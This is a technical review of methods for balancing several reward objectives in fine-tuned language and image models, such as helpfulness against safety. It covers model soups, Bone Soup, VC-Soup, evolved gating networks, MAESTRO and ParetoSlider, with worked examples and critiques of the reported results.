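A user who weights helpfulness and safety equally is better off if the model explains drug testing and refuses to help a burglar. Refusing to discuss drug testing lowers helpfulness by 0.40 and raises safety by only 0.12, while refusing the burglar lowers helpfulness by 0.51 and raises safety by 0.66. If we treat these differences as Δ₁ and Δ₂, the quadratic formula gives the safety specialist a coefficient of 0.23 on the drug testing question and 0.56 on the burglary question, so no single λ is right for both.

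Kong and colleagues' proof is limited because it assumes that a soup with fixed coefficients gives the same response to every prompt. In fact, both specialists' outputs depend on the prompt, and a helpfulness specialist may already respond more cautiously to questions about burglary than to questions about drug testing. A fixed λ loses reward only to the extent that the best coefficient still varies between prompts after this adaptation. Gating networks are meant to recover that lost reward by setting the coefficients for each prompt.

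### Evenly spaced weights, unevenly spaced behaviour

In the BeaverTails soups, raising the helpfulness coefficient from 0.3 to 0.6 changes helpfulness by 0.74, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 or from 0.6 to 0.9 changes helpfulness by less than 0.1. A developer who offers evenly spaced settings therefore offers several near-duplicates at each end and few choices in the middle for users who want a compromise.

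The same thing happens with other ways of producing policies. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of three policies made by logit mixing, using one reward for better answers and another for safer ones. Each set contained the two extremes and one intermediate policy. For the prompt "Is it wrong to kill rabbits for fun?", the intermediate policy with weights (0.5, 0.5) gave nearly the same response as the extreme with weights (0, 1). The intermediate policy with weights of about (0.70, 0.30) gave a response unlike either extreme.

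Evenly spaced weights can also fail users with lopsided preferences. If the weights are 0.1 apart, someone who wants (0.95, 0.05) may get the policy for (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the weight on their lesser concern. Kim and colleagues' method, PALM, uses a grid with finer steps for small weights. It then trains policies one at a time, and only at weights where the existing policies might not be good enough.

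PALM can find where that is because the best attainable weighted sum is a convex function of the weights. Between two weights with known optima, the optimum is therefore at most the value on the straight line joining them. The invented specialists from earlier score (0.90, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.90). Each gives the optimum of 0.90 for a user who cares only about its reward, so the optimum for equal weights is also at most 0.90. The specialists give that user only 0.55, and the possible gap of 0.35 justifies another training run. If that run produces the even compromise at (0.70, 0.70), the optimum for weights of (0.75, 0.25) is at most 0.80, halfway between 0.70 and 0.90, and the helpfulness specialist already gives 0.725. With these three policies, no user can be more than about 0.09 below their optimum, so a developer who tolerates a loss of 0.1 can stop training.

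Kim and colleagues' largest test used four rewards. They started from a grid of 14,911 weights, trained 11 or 12 policies and kept five. For the same number of policies kept, PALM usually left the worst-served user closer to their optimum than evenly spaced or random weights did, but it also trained policies that it then discarded, which the alternatives did not. The tests did not include soups, but the convexity argument also holds for the best soup at each μ, so a developer could use it to decide which soups to evaluate.

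Kim and colleagues also point to a mismatch between the weights a user states and the behavior they want, which arises before any choice of λ. Someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may state (0.75, 0.25) and find that even the policy trained for those weights does not behave as they intended. A short menu of policies with sample responses would let them choose without stating numbers.

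### Whether the control works

Common metrics for a set of policies do not measure whether users get the policies meant for them. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with three video games. It compares an agent that takes preference weights as an input with two that ignore them. In a battle-arena game, one of the agents that ignore the weights had the highest hypervolume (1.33, against 0.37 for the agent that takes them) and the highest expected utility (2.31 against 1.69). Expected utility averages the value of the best available policy over many preference weights, so it assumes that every user receives the best policy for them.

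De las Heras Molins and colleagues define controllability as the degree to which changing the preferences changes behaviour as intended. They measure it for each reward with the rank correlation between the reward's weight and the amount of it that the agent earns. A value of 1 means that more weight always brings more reward, and −1 means that it always brings less. In Tetris, the three correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.87. In Snake, one was 0.96 and another was −0.66, so raising the weight on that reward tended to reduce how much of it the agent earned. Averaging the correlations across rewards would have hidden this problem, which they suggest may come from a badly designed reward.

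Rank correlation does not detect every mismatch between λ and μ. Helpfulness rises at every step in the table of BeaverTails soups, so its rank correlation with λ is 1. Yet the user with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 gets a soup worth 8% less to them than another one in the table. Rank correlation can detect an objective that falls as its weight rises, but not one that barely changes at some weights and jumps at others.

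### Choosing λ on validation data

The original recipe tries many soups on validation prompts and keeps the best, rather than setting λ = μ. With two rewards, 11 soups and 1,000 prompts, this requires generating 11,000 responses and scoring each with both reward models. With five rewards and the same spacing, it requires about a million responses. But the developer only has to do this once for all users. If preferences are a weighted sum, the developer can find the best soup for any μ from a stored list of each soup's average rewards. For other kinds of preference, the developer can score the stored responses again.

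Choosing λ by validation corrects for differences in scale and curvature without measuring them. In the *Bone Soups* example, it would recover the 0.643 lost to a wrong coefficient. The validation prompts need to resemble the ones users will send, because the best single λ depends on the mix of safe and risky questions. If nearly all the validation prompts are harmless, the search will tilt the soup towards the helpfulness specialist, and the result may be too permissive on dangerous requests.

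Searching over λ can only find compromises that some soup achieves. On BeaverTails, a user who weights helpfulness and safety equally gets a value of 0.517 from the soup with λ = μ. Every soup in the table is worth between 0.51 and 0.52 to them, and the one with a helpfulness coefficient of 0.4 is worth at most 0.55. Yet a reward-weighted policy that Kong and colleagues trained for weights of 0.4 and 0.6 scored about 0.34 for helpfulness and 1.00 for safety, which is worth 0.67 to the same user. The reward-weighted policy trained for equal weights was worth only 0.59, so stated preferences can be a poor guide to the right policy even without merging. These are single runs, but a finer grid of λ is unlikely to close the gap between 0.55 and 0.67.

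## Training different ingredients

If the best compromises lie outside the flat set of weights that merging can reach, a developer can move that set by merging different models. Bone Soup trains each model on a blend of the rewards instead of just one. VC-Soup still trains one model per reward, but first removes the training examples on which the rewards disagree. Rame and colleagues had already tried a simpler change, adding a model trained on a weighted sum of the rewards to the single-reward models. All of these methods still end by averaging weights, as plain soups do, so each user gets one network.

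### Bone Soup and its blending matrix

In *Bone Soups*, Xie and colleagues train one model per reward, but they train each model on all the rewards. In each run, a different reward gets a share b of the weight, between 0.5 and 1, and the others split the rest equally. (The paper calls this share β, but it is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) With three rewards and b = 0.6, the runs use the weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6).

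These weights form the columns of a matrix B, with b on the diagonal and c = (1 − b)/(N − 1) everywhere else, where N is the number of rewards. If b = 1, the off-diagonal entries are zero and the method reduces to a plain soup.

The merging coefficients follow from the user's preference weights. A merge with coefficients λ combines models whose training weights average to Bλ. Xie and colleagues choose λ so that this average equals μ, which means λ = B⁻¹μ. For this matrix the solution is

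λᵢ = (μᵢ − c) / (b − c).

In the three-reward case, a user with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gets coefficients of (0.75, 0.25, 0). The rule is exact only if the best policy moves along a straight line as μ changes, but a short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. Models trained on similar blends should therefore merge well for preferences between them.

Blending rewards also helps with compromises that specialists rarely give. In the earlier example with three responses and a KL penalty of 0.1, each specialist gave the good compromise 0.67% of the time. A policy trained on a 0.6/0.4 blend of the same two rewards would give it 95% of the time, and one trained on a 0.8/0.2 blend would give it 27% of the time. Because Bone Soup addresses two causes of the shortfall, curvature and missing compromises, its results are harder to attribute to either one.

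### The two-reward example with blended training

In the worked example with parameters x and y, the optimum for equal preference weights is (2, −0.6), where the weighted reward is −2.6. The best plain soup falls 0.257 short of that. With b = 0.6, the first Bone Soup model trains on 0.6r₁ + 0.4r₂ and ends at (1.8, −0.455), and the second trains on 0.4r₁ + 0.6r₂ and ends at (2.2, −0.714). The formula gives each a coefficient of 0.5, and their average is about (2, −0.584), with a weighted reward of −2.601. This is 0.0006 below the optimum, a gap over 400 times smaller than that of the best plain soup.

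Bone Soup improves on plain soups because its line is much shorter and lies near the middle of the curve of best compromises, where it hardly leaves the curve. The line for plain soups runs straight from one end of the curve to the other.

That short line covers only users whose weight on r₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6. For everyone else, the formula gives one model a negative coefficient, which puts the merged model on the extension of the line, past the other model. For example, a user who cares only about r₂ gets coefficients of −2 and 3. The table shows each method's shortfall from the optimum.

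| Weight on r₂ | Plain soup, λ = μ | Plain soup, best λ | Bone Soup, b = 0.8 | Bone Soup, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.498 | 0.874 |
| 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.263 |
| 0.25 | 0.723 | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.257 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| 0.75 | 0.389 | 0.092 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.092 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.219 |

Blending moves the loss from the middle of the front to its ends, and b controls how far. A value near 0.5 gives excellent even compromises but poor extremes, while a value near 1 brings back the poor compromises of plain soups. Validating λ doesn't fix the ends. With b = 0.6, even the best point on the extended line loses 0.615 for a user who cares only about r₁.

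With b = 0.6 and preference weights spaced 0.1 apart, 8 of the 11 settings for two rewards fall outside the blended range and need a negative coefficient, as do 51 of the 66 settings for three. Xie and colleagues apply the same formula to all these settings. They argue that negative coefficients can reach good policies that ordinary interpolation cannot, and report that the extrapolated ends of their question-answering fronts outperformed the plain specialists. This is impossible in the worked example, where the specialists are perfect, so the real specialists evidently were not.

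When Shi and colleagues merged full specialists with coefficients of 3 and −2, the resulting model repeated a single word. Blended models lie much closer together, so the same coefficients move the merged model only about as far out as the specialists themselves. Noise is a more likely problem. If the two runs have independent random errors of the same size, coefficients of 3 and −2 multiply the error by about 3.6, compared with 1.4 for the coefficients that b = 0.8 requires. Xie and colleagues warn against a small b because, they say, very similar models connect poorly. But similar models should be easier to connect, and magnified noise seems a better reason to avoid a small b.

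Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later proved in *Merge and Guide* that Bone Soup beats plain soups with λ = μ over a middle range of preferences. The range covers weights from 0.14 to 0.86 for b = 0.6, and from 0.09 to 0.91 for b = 0.8. The proof assumes two rewards that each fall off equally in all directions from their peak, one more steeply than the other. Under this assumption, every best compromise is already a plain soup with suitable coefficients. The theorem therefore shows that Bone Soup picks better coefficients than λ = μ, but not that it finds compromises plain soups would miss.

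### Bone Soup in experiments

Xie and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the first, the language model T5-large used supplied texts to write long answers to questions, and reward models scored the answers for factuality, relevance and completeness. In the other two, Llama-2-7B acted as an assistant on HH-RLHF prompts and summarised Reddit posts. Xie and colleagues chose b from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 by training with each value for a fifth of the usual steps and comparing hypervolumes. Their plain soups used λ = μ.

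| Rewards | Plain soups | Logit mixing | Rewards-in-Context | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.08 | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness, humour | 1.12 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 1.24 |
| Faithfulness, general preference (summaries) | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| Factuality, relevance | 0.28 | – | – | 0.35 |
| Completeness, relevance | 0.82 | – | – | 0.86 |
| Factuality, completeness | 0.17 | – | – | 0.20 |

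Bone Soup had a higher hypervolume than plain soups on every pair. On summaries it did worse than Rewards-in-Context, but only 6 of the 11 Rewards-in-Context policies were undominated, and their scores followed the preference weights less reliably.

Xie and colleagues also trained reward-weighted policies for question answering. The resulting fronts contained only two or three policies each, so their hypervolumes (0.27, 0.61 and 0.16) can't be compared with those of the fuller fronts in the table. In the plots, Bone Soup came close to reward weighting on factuality and relevance, and did better on the other two pairs and on all three rewards together. It also beat plain soups across three random seeds, and when GPT-4 judged factuality and relevance. Xie and colleagues did not ask people to judge the answers.

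The exact blend seems to matter less than blending at all. In the short trial runs, b = 0.6 looked best for all three question-answering pairs. After full training, the highest hypervolumes came from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 respectively, by small margins. Eight irregular blending matrices also beat plain soups on every pair, and one of them tied with b = 0.7 for the second-best average rank.

The rule for λ matters more. When Xie and colleagues kept the blended models but set λ = μ, the results on factuality and completeness were worse than with plain soups. This is because, with two rewards and b = 0.6, even a user who cares about only one reward would get a model trained with 40% of the weight on the other.

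Bone Soup improved the ends of the front as well as the middle, so these results do not show that curvature was the main problem. If it were, Bone Soup should gain in the middle and lose a little at the ends, as in the worked example. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the average squared distance between neighbouring policies rose from 0.24 to 0.33, which is consistent with a longer front. The paper does not give scores for individual preference weights, so the size of the gain in the middle is unknown.

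Better training is a simpler explanation for the results at the ends of the front. The KL divergence from the initial model rose quickly during the factuality specialist's run and triggered an early stop. Runs on blended rewards were steadier and reached higher factuality, despite giving it less weight. Xie and colleagues suggest that combining several reward models offsets the errors in each. The summarization results also point to better training. Lee and colleagues found that quality and faithfulness scores for Reddit summaries were nearly unrelated, which leaves little trade-off for curvature to affect, yet hypervolume rose most on summarization, from 0.61 to 1.12.

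After merging, Bone Soup also moves the model a further 10% to 50% away from the initial model, by an amount chosen on validation data. This step improved the front for helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer could do the same to a plain soup, but the paper describes the step only for Bone Soup, so some of Bone Soup's advantage may come from this step.

### Keeping the specialists and adding a compromise

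*Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) describes opposite weaknesses in the two standard methods. Reward weighting produces a model that doesn't specialise in any objective, while merging very different specialists can produce a policy that does badly on all of them. Using both specialists and models trained on weighted rewards as ingredients may avoid both problems.

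Rame and colleagues found that their captioning soups improved when they added one reward-weighted policy. They suggest that such a policy can provide an intermediate point between specialists that are too far apart. In the worked example, a single extra run reduces the loss even though connectivity is perfect. If a developer trains the two specialists and the optimum for equal weights, (2, −0.6), then interpolates between neighbouring models, the line bends in the middle and follows the curve of best compromises more closely. With the best coefficients, the loss is zero at weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 on r₂. It is 0.038 at 0.25 and 0.005 at 0.75, compared with 0.263 and 0.092 for the best soups of the two specialists alone.

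Unlike Bone Soup, this method loses no performance at the ends of the trade-off curve and needs no extrapolation. With more than two rewards, one central model still leaves gaps along the edges between pairs of specialists, so a developer might want extra training runs for the pairs users ask for most.

For opposed rewards, Rame and colleagues propose starting every specialist from a model trained on all the rewards. This proposal is untested and would address a different cause. If every specialist still reached the maximum of its own quadratic reward, the new starting point would change nothing, because the maxima would not move. It could help only by keeping the specialists connected, or by leaving each of them nearer a good compromise when training stops early.

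### VC-Soup and agreement between rewards

The method in *VC-Soup* changes the data and leaves the merging rule alone. It trains with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, the method takes the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score on every reward, after dividing each reward by its standard deviation so that the scales match. It then measures how close this list of gaps points to the direction in which all the rewards improve equally. For two rewards with gaps g₁ and g₂, the consistency score is

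(g₁ + g₂) / √(2(g₁² + g₂²)).

Gaps of (1, 1) score 1, gaps of (2, 0) score 0.71, gaps of (2, −1) score 0.32, and gaps of (1, −1) score 0. The filter keeps pairs that score at least a threshold τ. With two rewards and τ = 0.7, the preferred answer is at least as good as the other on both rewards in nearly all the remaining pairs.

The paper argues that this filter improves linear mode connectivity. Conflicting examples push the specialists' parameters in opposite directions, so removing these examples should keep the specialists closer together. The paper's bound on the loss from merging extends the earlier distance-based limit for the equal soup to other coefficients. In the experiments, the models trained on filtered data were closer together in every layer, and their parameter changes pointed in more similar directions. Part of this may reflect shorter training, since a strict filter leaves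 fewer examples and so fewer updates. A comparison with random subsets of the same size would separate the two effects.

The scores below come from LLaMA2-7B trained on HH-RLHF, with 200 test prompts.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| Harmlessness specialist | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| Plain soup | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| Helpfulness specialist, filtered data | 2.10 | 0.12 |
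| Harmlessness specialist, filtered data | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| VC-Soup | 2.20 | 0.57 |

VC-Soup clearly dominates the plain soup, but probably not because it restores connectivity, since the plain soup's scores show no sign that connectivity was lost. The plain soup scores far better on both helpfulness and harmlessness than a coin toss between the two unfiltered specialists, which would average 0.38 and −0.72 respectively. The paper does not give the plain soup's coefficients, but that soup satisfies Hypothesis 1 for any coefficient on the helpfulness specialist between 0.31 and 0.81.

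The filter seems to work mainly by changing what each specialist learns. Filtering lowers the helpfulness specialist's helpfulness score by 0.28 points and raises its harmlessness score by 2.67. Even without merging, this specialist dominates the plain soup, and it accounts for about half of VC-Soup's gain over the plain soup when the two scores are added. Training on answers that are both more helpful and more harmless has much the same effect as training on a blend of the two rewards, so VC-Soup and Bone Soup are more alike than their descriptions suggest.

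Filtering improves the middle of the front but worsens its ends. The unfiltered specialists differ by 3.99 points in helpfulness and 3.67 in harmlessness, while the filtered ones differ by only 0.85 and 0.59. A user who cares only about harmlessness would get a score of 0.71 from the filtered specialist instead of 1.12 from the unfiltered one. The paper likewise reports that the front moves outwards but becomes shorter as τ rises.

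A strict filter also removes the examples that show how to settle a real conflict between objectives. On a dangerous question, the more helpful answer is often the less harmless one, so the filter discards the pair. If the training pairs resemble Lee and colleagues' HH-RLHF sample, where the two scores agreed on only 26% of pairs, a filter with τ = 0.7 would discard at least about three quarters of them.

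With honesty as a third reward, the plain soup scored 1.28 for helpfulness, −1.38 for harmlessness and 0.68 for honesty. VC-Soup scored 2.62, 0.11 and 4.44. It also beat the unfiltered helpfulness and honesty specialists on their own rewards, another sign that those specialists had not maximized those rewards. A single model trained on a weighted sum of the three DPO losses scored 1.78, 0.46 and 2.04, beating VC-Soup only on harmlessness. GPT-4 preferred VC-Soup's answers to every other method's when judging helpfulness and harmlessness, and when judging helpfulness and safety on BeaverTails.

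### What the new ingredients cost

The table shows the number of full training runs, with preference weights spaced 0.1 apart for reward weighting. The Bone Soup count includes the short runs used to choose b, which test three options for each model at a fifth of the usual training length.

| Method | Two rewards | Three rewards | To add a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain soups | 2 | 3 | Train one specialist |
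| Specialists and one equally weighted policy | 3 | 4 | Train one specialist and a new central policy |
| Bone Soup | 3.2 | 4.8 | Retrain every model |
| VC-Soup | 2, on less data | 3, on less data | Filter again and retrain every model |
| Reward weighting | 11 | 66 | Retrain every policy |

Some of these runs require more resources than others. Bone Soup scores each training response with every reward model, though Xie and colleagues consider the added computation small. VC-Soup needs a reward model for each value before it can filter data, whereas DPO specialists can train on preference pairs without one.

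Both methods still take far less compute than a fine grid of reward-weighted runs, but the ingredients are no longer independent. Each one depends on all the rewards, so a change to one reward model affects them all. Adding a central policy to ordinary specialists preserves more of that independence, since only the central policy has to be retrained.

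## Replacing the single set of merged weights

Plain soups, Bone Soup and VC-Soup all average several models' weights into one model per user and use that model for every prompt. Some newer methods vary the merging coefficients by layer and input. Others train a single policy that takes the preference weights as an input, or merge something other than policies.

### A small network that sets the coefficients

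Kong and colleagues start from the same specialists as a plain soup, each stored as a low-rank adapter on the feed-forward blocks of a shared model. Their method, Evolutionary Soups, adds a small network called a gate, which computes merging coefficients at each layer from a token's internal representation. The layer's output is the shared model's output plus the specialists' adjustments, weighted by these coefficients. The mix can therefore differ between layers and between tokens.

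A gate that always returns the same coefficients gives a plain soup if the mixing happens inside each adapted matrix. If the mixing happens at the end of the feed-forward block, as the paper's formula suggests, the result is only close to a soup, because the block contains a non-linear step. Gates can therefore reproduce any soup exactly in the first case and approximately in the second.

Separate coefficients for each layer can also reach more compromises. In the *Bone Soups* example, the best compromise for equal preference weights lies halfway between the specialists in x and 80% of the way in y. No soup reaches that point, but if x and y were in different layers, coefficients of 0.5 and 0.8 would reach it exactly. The coefficients within a layer still sum to 1, so they cannot produce a compromise that needs a change neither specialist made. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

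The gate has about a million parameters, compared with 93 million in each adapter, which makes it small enough for an evolutionary search. On BeaverTails, the search keeps a population of 20 gates and runs for 30 rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. Create new gates by combining the parameters of existing ones and adding random noise.
2. Let every gate, old and new, answer 1,024 fresh prompts, and score the answers on each reward.
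3. Discard the dominated gates.
4. From the rest, repeatedly keep the gate that adds most to the hypervolume, until the population is full.

The last step favours compromises. Of the four undominated policies in the invented example, the even compromise covers the largest area measured from (0, 0), 0.49, so it comes first. The cautious compromise then adds 0.06, the helpfulness specialist 0.04 and the harmlessness specialist 0.01. A population with only two places would therefore contain the two compromises and neither specialist.

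After the search, the developer picks the gate in the final population that scores best for the user's preference weights. The gate itself does not use those weights.

### What the expansion theorem assumes

In Theorem 2, Kong and colleagues compare these gates with two simpler kinds, one that uses fixed coefficients and one that picks a single set of coefficients per prompt for all layers. They state that the layer-by-layer gates can reach strictly more reward combinations, including some that no simpler gate dominates.

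The proof assumes that a token's representation at each layer contains everything needed to choose the best coefficients there, and that one continuous function, shared by all layers, maps the representation to those coefficients. This is a strong assumption for the first layer, which has barely begun to process the prompt. A single gate takes a summary of the whole prompt, so a layer-by-layer gate may not always be able to reproduce its coefficients.

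The paper argues that the gain is strict by citing its own measurement of the loss from setting λ = μ and earlier research on what different layers of a language model represent. Neither shows that the best coefficients differ between layers. The claim about undominated points is also weaker than it sounds, because the best of the simpler gates already satisfy it. They belong to the larger set, and no simpler gate dominates them.

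The search can miss policies that a gate is able to represent. A gate can reproduce any specialist by giving it a coefficient of 1 everywhere, but on the assistant task, the evolved gate chosen for helpfulness alone scored 0.893, while the helpfulness specialist scored 0.955.

### Ends and middle on three tasks

The experiments used LLaMA-2-7B on three tasks: helpfulness and safety on BeaverTails questions; harmlessness, helpfulness and humour for an assistant; and quality, faithfulness and a general preference score for summaries. The table shows averages of the weighted rewards that Kong and colleagues report, scaled so that 0 is the worst score of any tested policy and 1 is the best. "Ends" covers users who care about only one reward. "Middle" covers weights from 0.4 to 0.6 on BeaverTails and, for the other tasks, the three ways to assign weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to the rewards.

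| Task | Users | Soups | Logit mixing | Reward weighting | Evolutionary Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Ends | 0.972 | 0.972 | 0.826 | 0.970 |
| | Middle | 0.553 | 0.541 | 0.643 | 0.626 |
| Assistant | Ends | 0.875 | 0.878 | 0.873 | 0.853 |
| | Middle | 0.584 | 0.578 | 0.636 | 0.636 |
| Summaries | Ends | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.923 | 0.883 |
| | Middle | 0.492 | 0.494 | 0.485 | 0.593 |

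Evolutionary Soups does better in the middle of the trade-off range and slightly worse at the ends, as expected from its selection rule. Logit mixing hardly differs from rewarded soups, even though in theory it gives the exact optimum under a KL penalty.

But the comparison favors Evolutionary Soups, because the developer picks the best of up to 20 or 40 gates for each user, whereas with the soups each user just receives the one with λ = μ.

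Suppose a developer offers only two of the BeaverTails soups, with coefficients of 0.1 and 0.9 on the helpfulness specialist, and gives each user the one closer to the specialist for the reward they prefer. Based on the individual rewards worked out earlier, this rule averages 0.764 over the eleven preference settings. Soups with λ = μ average 0.750 and Evolutionary Soups average 0.776, so the rule closes more than half the gap between them without any search. At weights of 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on safety, the rule gives 0.690, compared with 0.691 for the evolved gate.

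The rest of the gap reflects real compromises. At equal weights, neither near-specialist scores above 0.517, while the evolved gate scores 0.613. Kong and colleagues also report the largest weighted shortfall from a perfect score, which averages 0.135 for Evolutionary Soups, 0.190 for soups with λ = μ, and 0.22 for the two-soup rule. At equal weights, these figures imply that Evolutionary Soups has a gate scoring at least 0.59 on both rewards, while the equal soup averages 0.31 on its weaker reward.

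With all the weight on safety, the reward-weighted baseline has the same training task as the safety specialist, yet it scored 0.651 and the specialist scored 0.960. Kong and colleagues trained each reward-weighted policy only once, so the results may be very noisy. If users could choose among the eleven policies, as they can with evolved gates, the baseline's average would rise from 0.709 to about 0.82, the highest of any method. However, that figure depends heavily on one unusually good run and comes from choosing policies by their test scores.

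A fair test would give every method a similar number of candidates, choose among them on the same validation prompts, and repeat the training with several seeds. It would also match the search effort, since the BeaverTails search generated at least 600,000 responses, enough for a very thorough search over λ. Soups with a separate fixed coefficient for each layer would be another useful baseline. They still merge into one ordinary network, so comparing against them would show whether the coefficients need to depend on the input.

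The paper's ablation provides only part of that answer. On BeaverTails with LLaMA-2-7B, an evolved gate that picks one set of coefficients per prompt averaged 0.750, the same as plain soups, so most of the gain seems to come from varying the coefficients by layer. With Qwen2-7B, however, the per-prompt gate scored 0.804 and the layer-by-layer gate 0.806. The paper also compares evolution with gradient training, but the gradient-training results come from a rival method with a different design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evolution.

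Across the three tasks, training the specialists took 152 GPU-hours and evolving the gates took another 350, for a total of 502, compared with 944 for reward weighting. At run time, Evolutionary Soups needs little extra memory because the adapters are small, but according to the paper, the compute needed for generation grows in proportion to the number of specialists, as it does for logit mixing.

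### One policy with the preference weights in its prompt

A developer can avoid merging by training one policy on many preferences and specifying in each prompt which one applies. In MAESTRO, the method of Lee and colleagues, each prompt opens with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each goal. Training then rewards the policy's answer with the sum of its scores on the goals, weighted in those proportions. Unlike a soup, the policy is therefore trained on the trade-offs that users will request.

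Lee and colleagues draw the preferences used in training from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over weights that sum to 1. With two goals, it has two parameters. Setting both to 1 makes all preferences equally likely, 0.5 favours preferences that put most of the weight on one goal, and 5 favours near-equal weights. On HH-RLHF, 5 was the best of these three settings when the goals were harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst when they were humour and helpfulness.

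MAESTRO therefore adjusts the distribution as training goes on. It starts with both parameters at 1. In each round, the policy answers eight prompts with sampled preferences, and the algorithm estimates how each parameter αᵢ affects the average weighted score. If that estimate is gᵢ, the parameter becomes

αᵢ · exp(−η·gᵢ),

where η is 0.1 with two goals. This shifts the distribution towards preferences with low scores, and the policy then trains on 64 prompts drawn from the new distribution. For the adjustment, Lee and colleagues replace each reward with a smoothed rank within the batch, so a reward with a larger numerical range doesn't dominate.

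The best attainable value differs between users. In the invented example, it is 0.90 for a user who cares about one reward and 0.70 for a user who weights both equally. The adjustment would keep favouring the second user even if the policy already served them perfectly, because their score would still be lower. PALM avoids this by using the possible gap from the optimum instead of the score.

The table gives averages over five seeds, using BeaverTails for the first two pairs and Reddit posts for the third. The last column adds the published value to the worst-served user and the published spread between the worst- and best-served users.

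| Goals | Method | Hypervolume | Average value | Worst-served user | Best-served user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | Soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 2.33 |
| | Bone Soup | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 2.41 |
| | MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.92 |
| Helpfulness, humour | Soups | 5.54 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 2.35 |
| | Bone Soup | 6.98 | 1.23 | 0.67 | 2.49 |
| | MAESTRO | 8.87 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 2.19 |
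| Summary quality, faithfulness | Soups | 0.92 | 0.33 | −0.27 | 1.68 |
| | Bone Soup | 1.47 | 0.65 | −0.18 | 2.07 |
| | MAESTRO | 1.48 | 0.60 | −0.28 | 1.87 |

On both BeaverTails pairs, MAESTRO helps the worst-served users most but helps the best-served user less than soups do. Evolutionary Soups makes a similar trade-off. On summaries, where the goals conflict little, MAESTRO performs about as well as Bone Soup. When Lee and colleagues replaced the quality score with another general preference score, MAESTRO gave nearly the same summaries whatever the weights, and even separate reward-weighted runs varied only slightly.

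The five-seed results don't include reward weighting. It appears only in the plots, where MAESTRO matches or beats it. Lee and colleagues ran Bone Soup without its extrapolation step because the published code tunes that step on data that overlap with the training set.

With two goals, MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU-hours to train, compared with 18.53 for rewarded soups and 101.94 for eleven reward-weighted runs. Training MAESTRO takes about as much compute as one ordinary run, and at run time it needs only a slightly longer prompt. Adding a goal would normally mean retraining, but a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness could trace most of the Pareto front for humour and helpfulness when only the prompt changed. Both pairs include helpfulness, which probably made the transfer easier.

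A single policy that ignored the stated preference would be trained with each of two rewards at half weight on average, so the KL penalty, at the same β, would constrain it twice as strongly as a specialist. Lee and colleagues report gains from lowering β to compensate. But a lower β tends to raise any method's unpenalised rewards, so the baselines would need the same adjustment before those gains could be evidence for MAESTRO.

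### Sliders for image models

*ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson et al., 2026) applies the same idea to diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in steps. In its main text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, small added networks convert the preference weights into adjustments to the model's internal signals at every block. These networks add about seven million parameters, less than 0.5% of the model.

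For each prompt, the training algorithm draws preference weights, generates a group of images and scores them on every reward. It rescales each reward within the group, computes a separate loss for each, and then combines the losses using the preference weights. The order matters when the rewards have different scales. If one reward varies by ten points between images and another by one point, an equal sum of the raw scores mostly reflects the first. When Golan and colleagues added the rewards first, the policy collapsed towards photorealism even at equal weights.

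On a trade-off between photorealism and sketch style, measured with scorers not used in training, ParetoSlider had a hypervolume of 0.024, soups 0.010 and separate models with fixed weights 0.007. ParetoSlider's largest visual jump between neighbouring settings was 0.529, against 0.625 for soups, where lower is smoother. Both methods followed the requested order of preferences closely, with rank correlations of 0.96 for ParetoSlider and 0.95 for soups.

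The hypervolumes are small, given that each score runs from 0 to 1. A single image model scoring about 0.15 on both goals would cover nearly as much as ParetoSlider. Low coverage is understandable because a picture can hardly be both a photograph and a sketch, but that conflict makes this an unusually severe test. The fixed-weight models also trained on a sum of the rewards, an approach that Golan and colleagues found to collapse, so they poorly represent well-tuned reward weighting.

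On six A100 GPUs, a training epoch took 17.3 minutes for a fixed-weight model. Conditioning the model on preferences added 0.7 minutes per epoch with two rewards and 1.3 minutes with three. The main text-to-image runs lasted 12 epochs, so training a preference-conditioned model with two rewards took about 3.6 hours after an initial warm-up on general image quality.

### Letting one goal lose ground during training

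Pareto-Lenient Consensus, by Tan and colleagues, changes the training procedure for reward weighting but still needs a separate run for each μ. They argue that ordinary training can stall when the gradients of opposed rewards cancel, even though it could reach a better compromise by letting one reward fall temporarily.

With several rewards, PPO estimates a separate advantage for each reward at every token, meaning how much better the result was than expected. When a token has a negative advantage on one reward but a positive combined advantage on the others, Pareto-Lenient Consensus shrinks the negative one, almost to zero if the combined advantage is large enough. Suppose a token has an advantage of 2 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness. With equal weights, ordinary reward weighting gives it 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. With a sharp filter, Pareto-Lenient Consensus drops the negative term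 and gives it 0.5 × 2 = 1.

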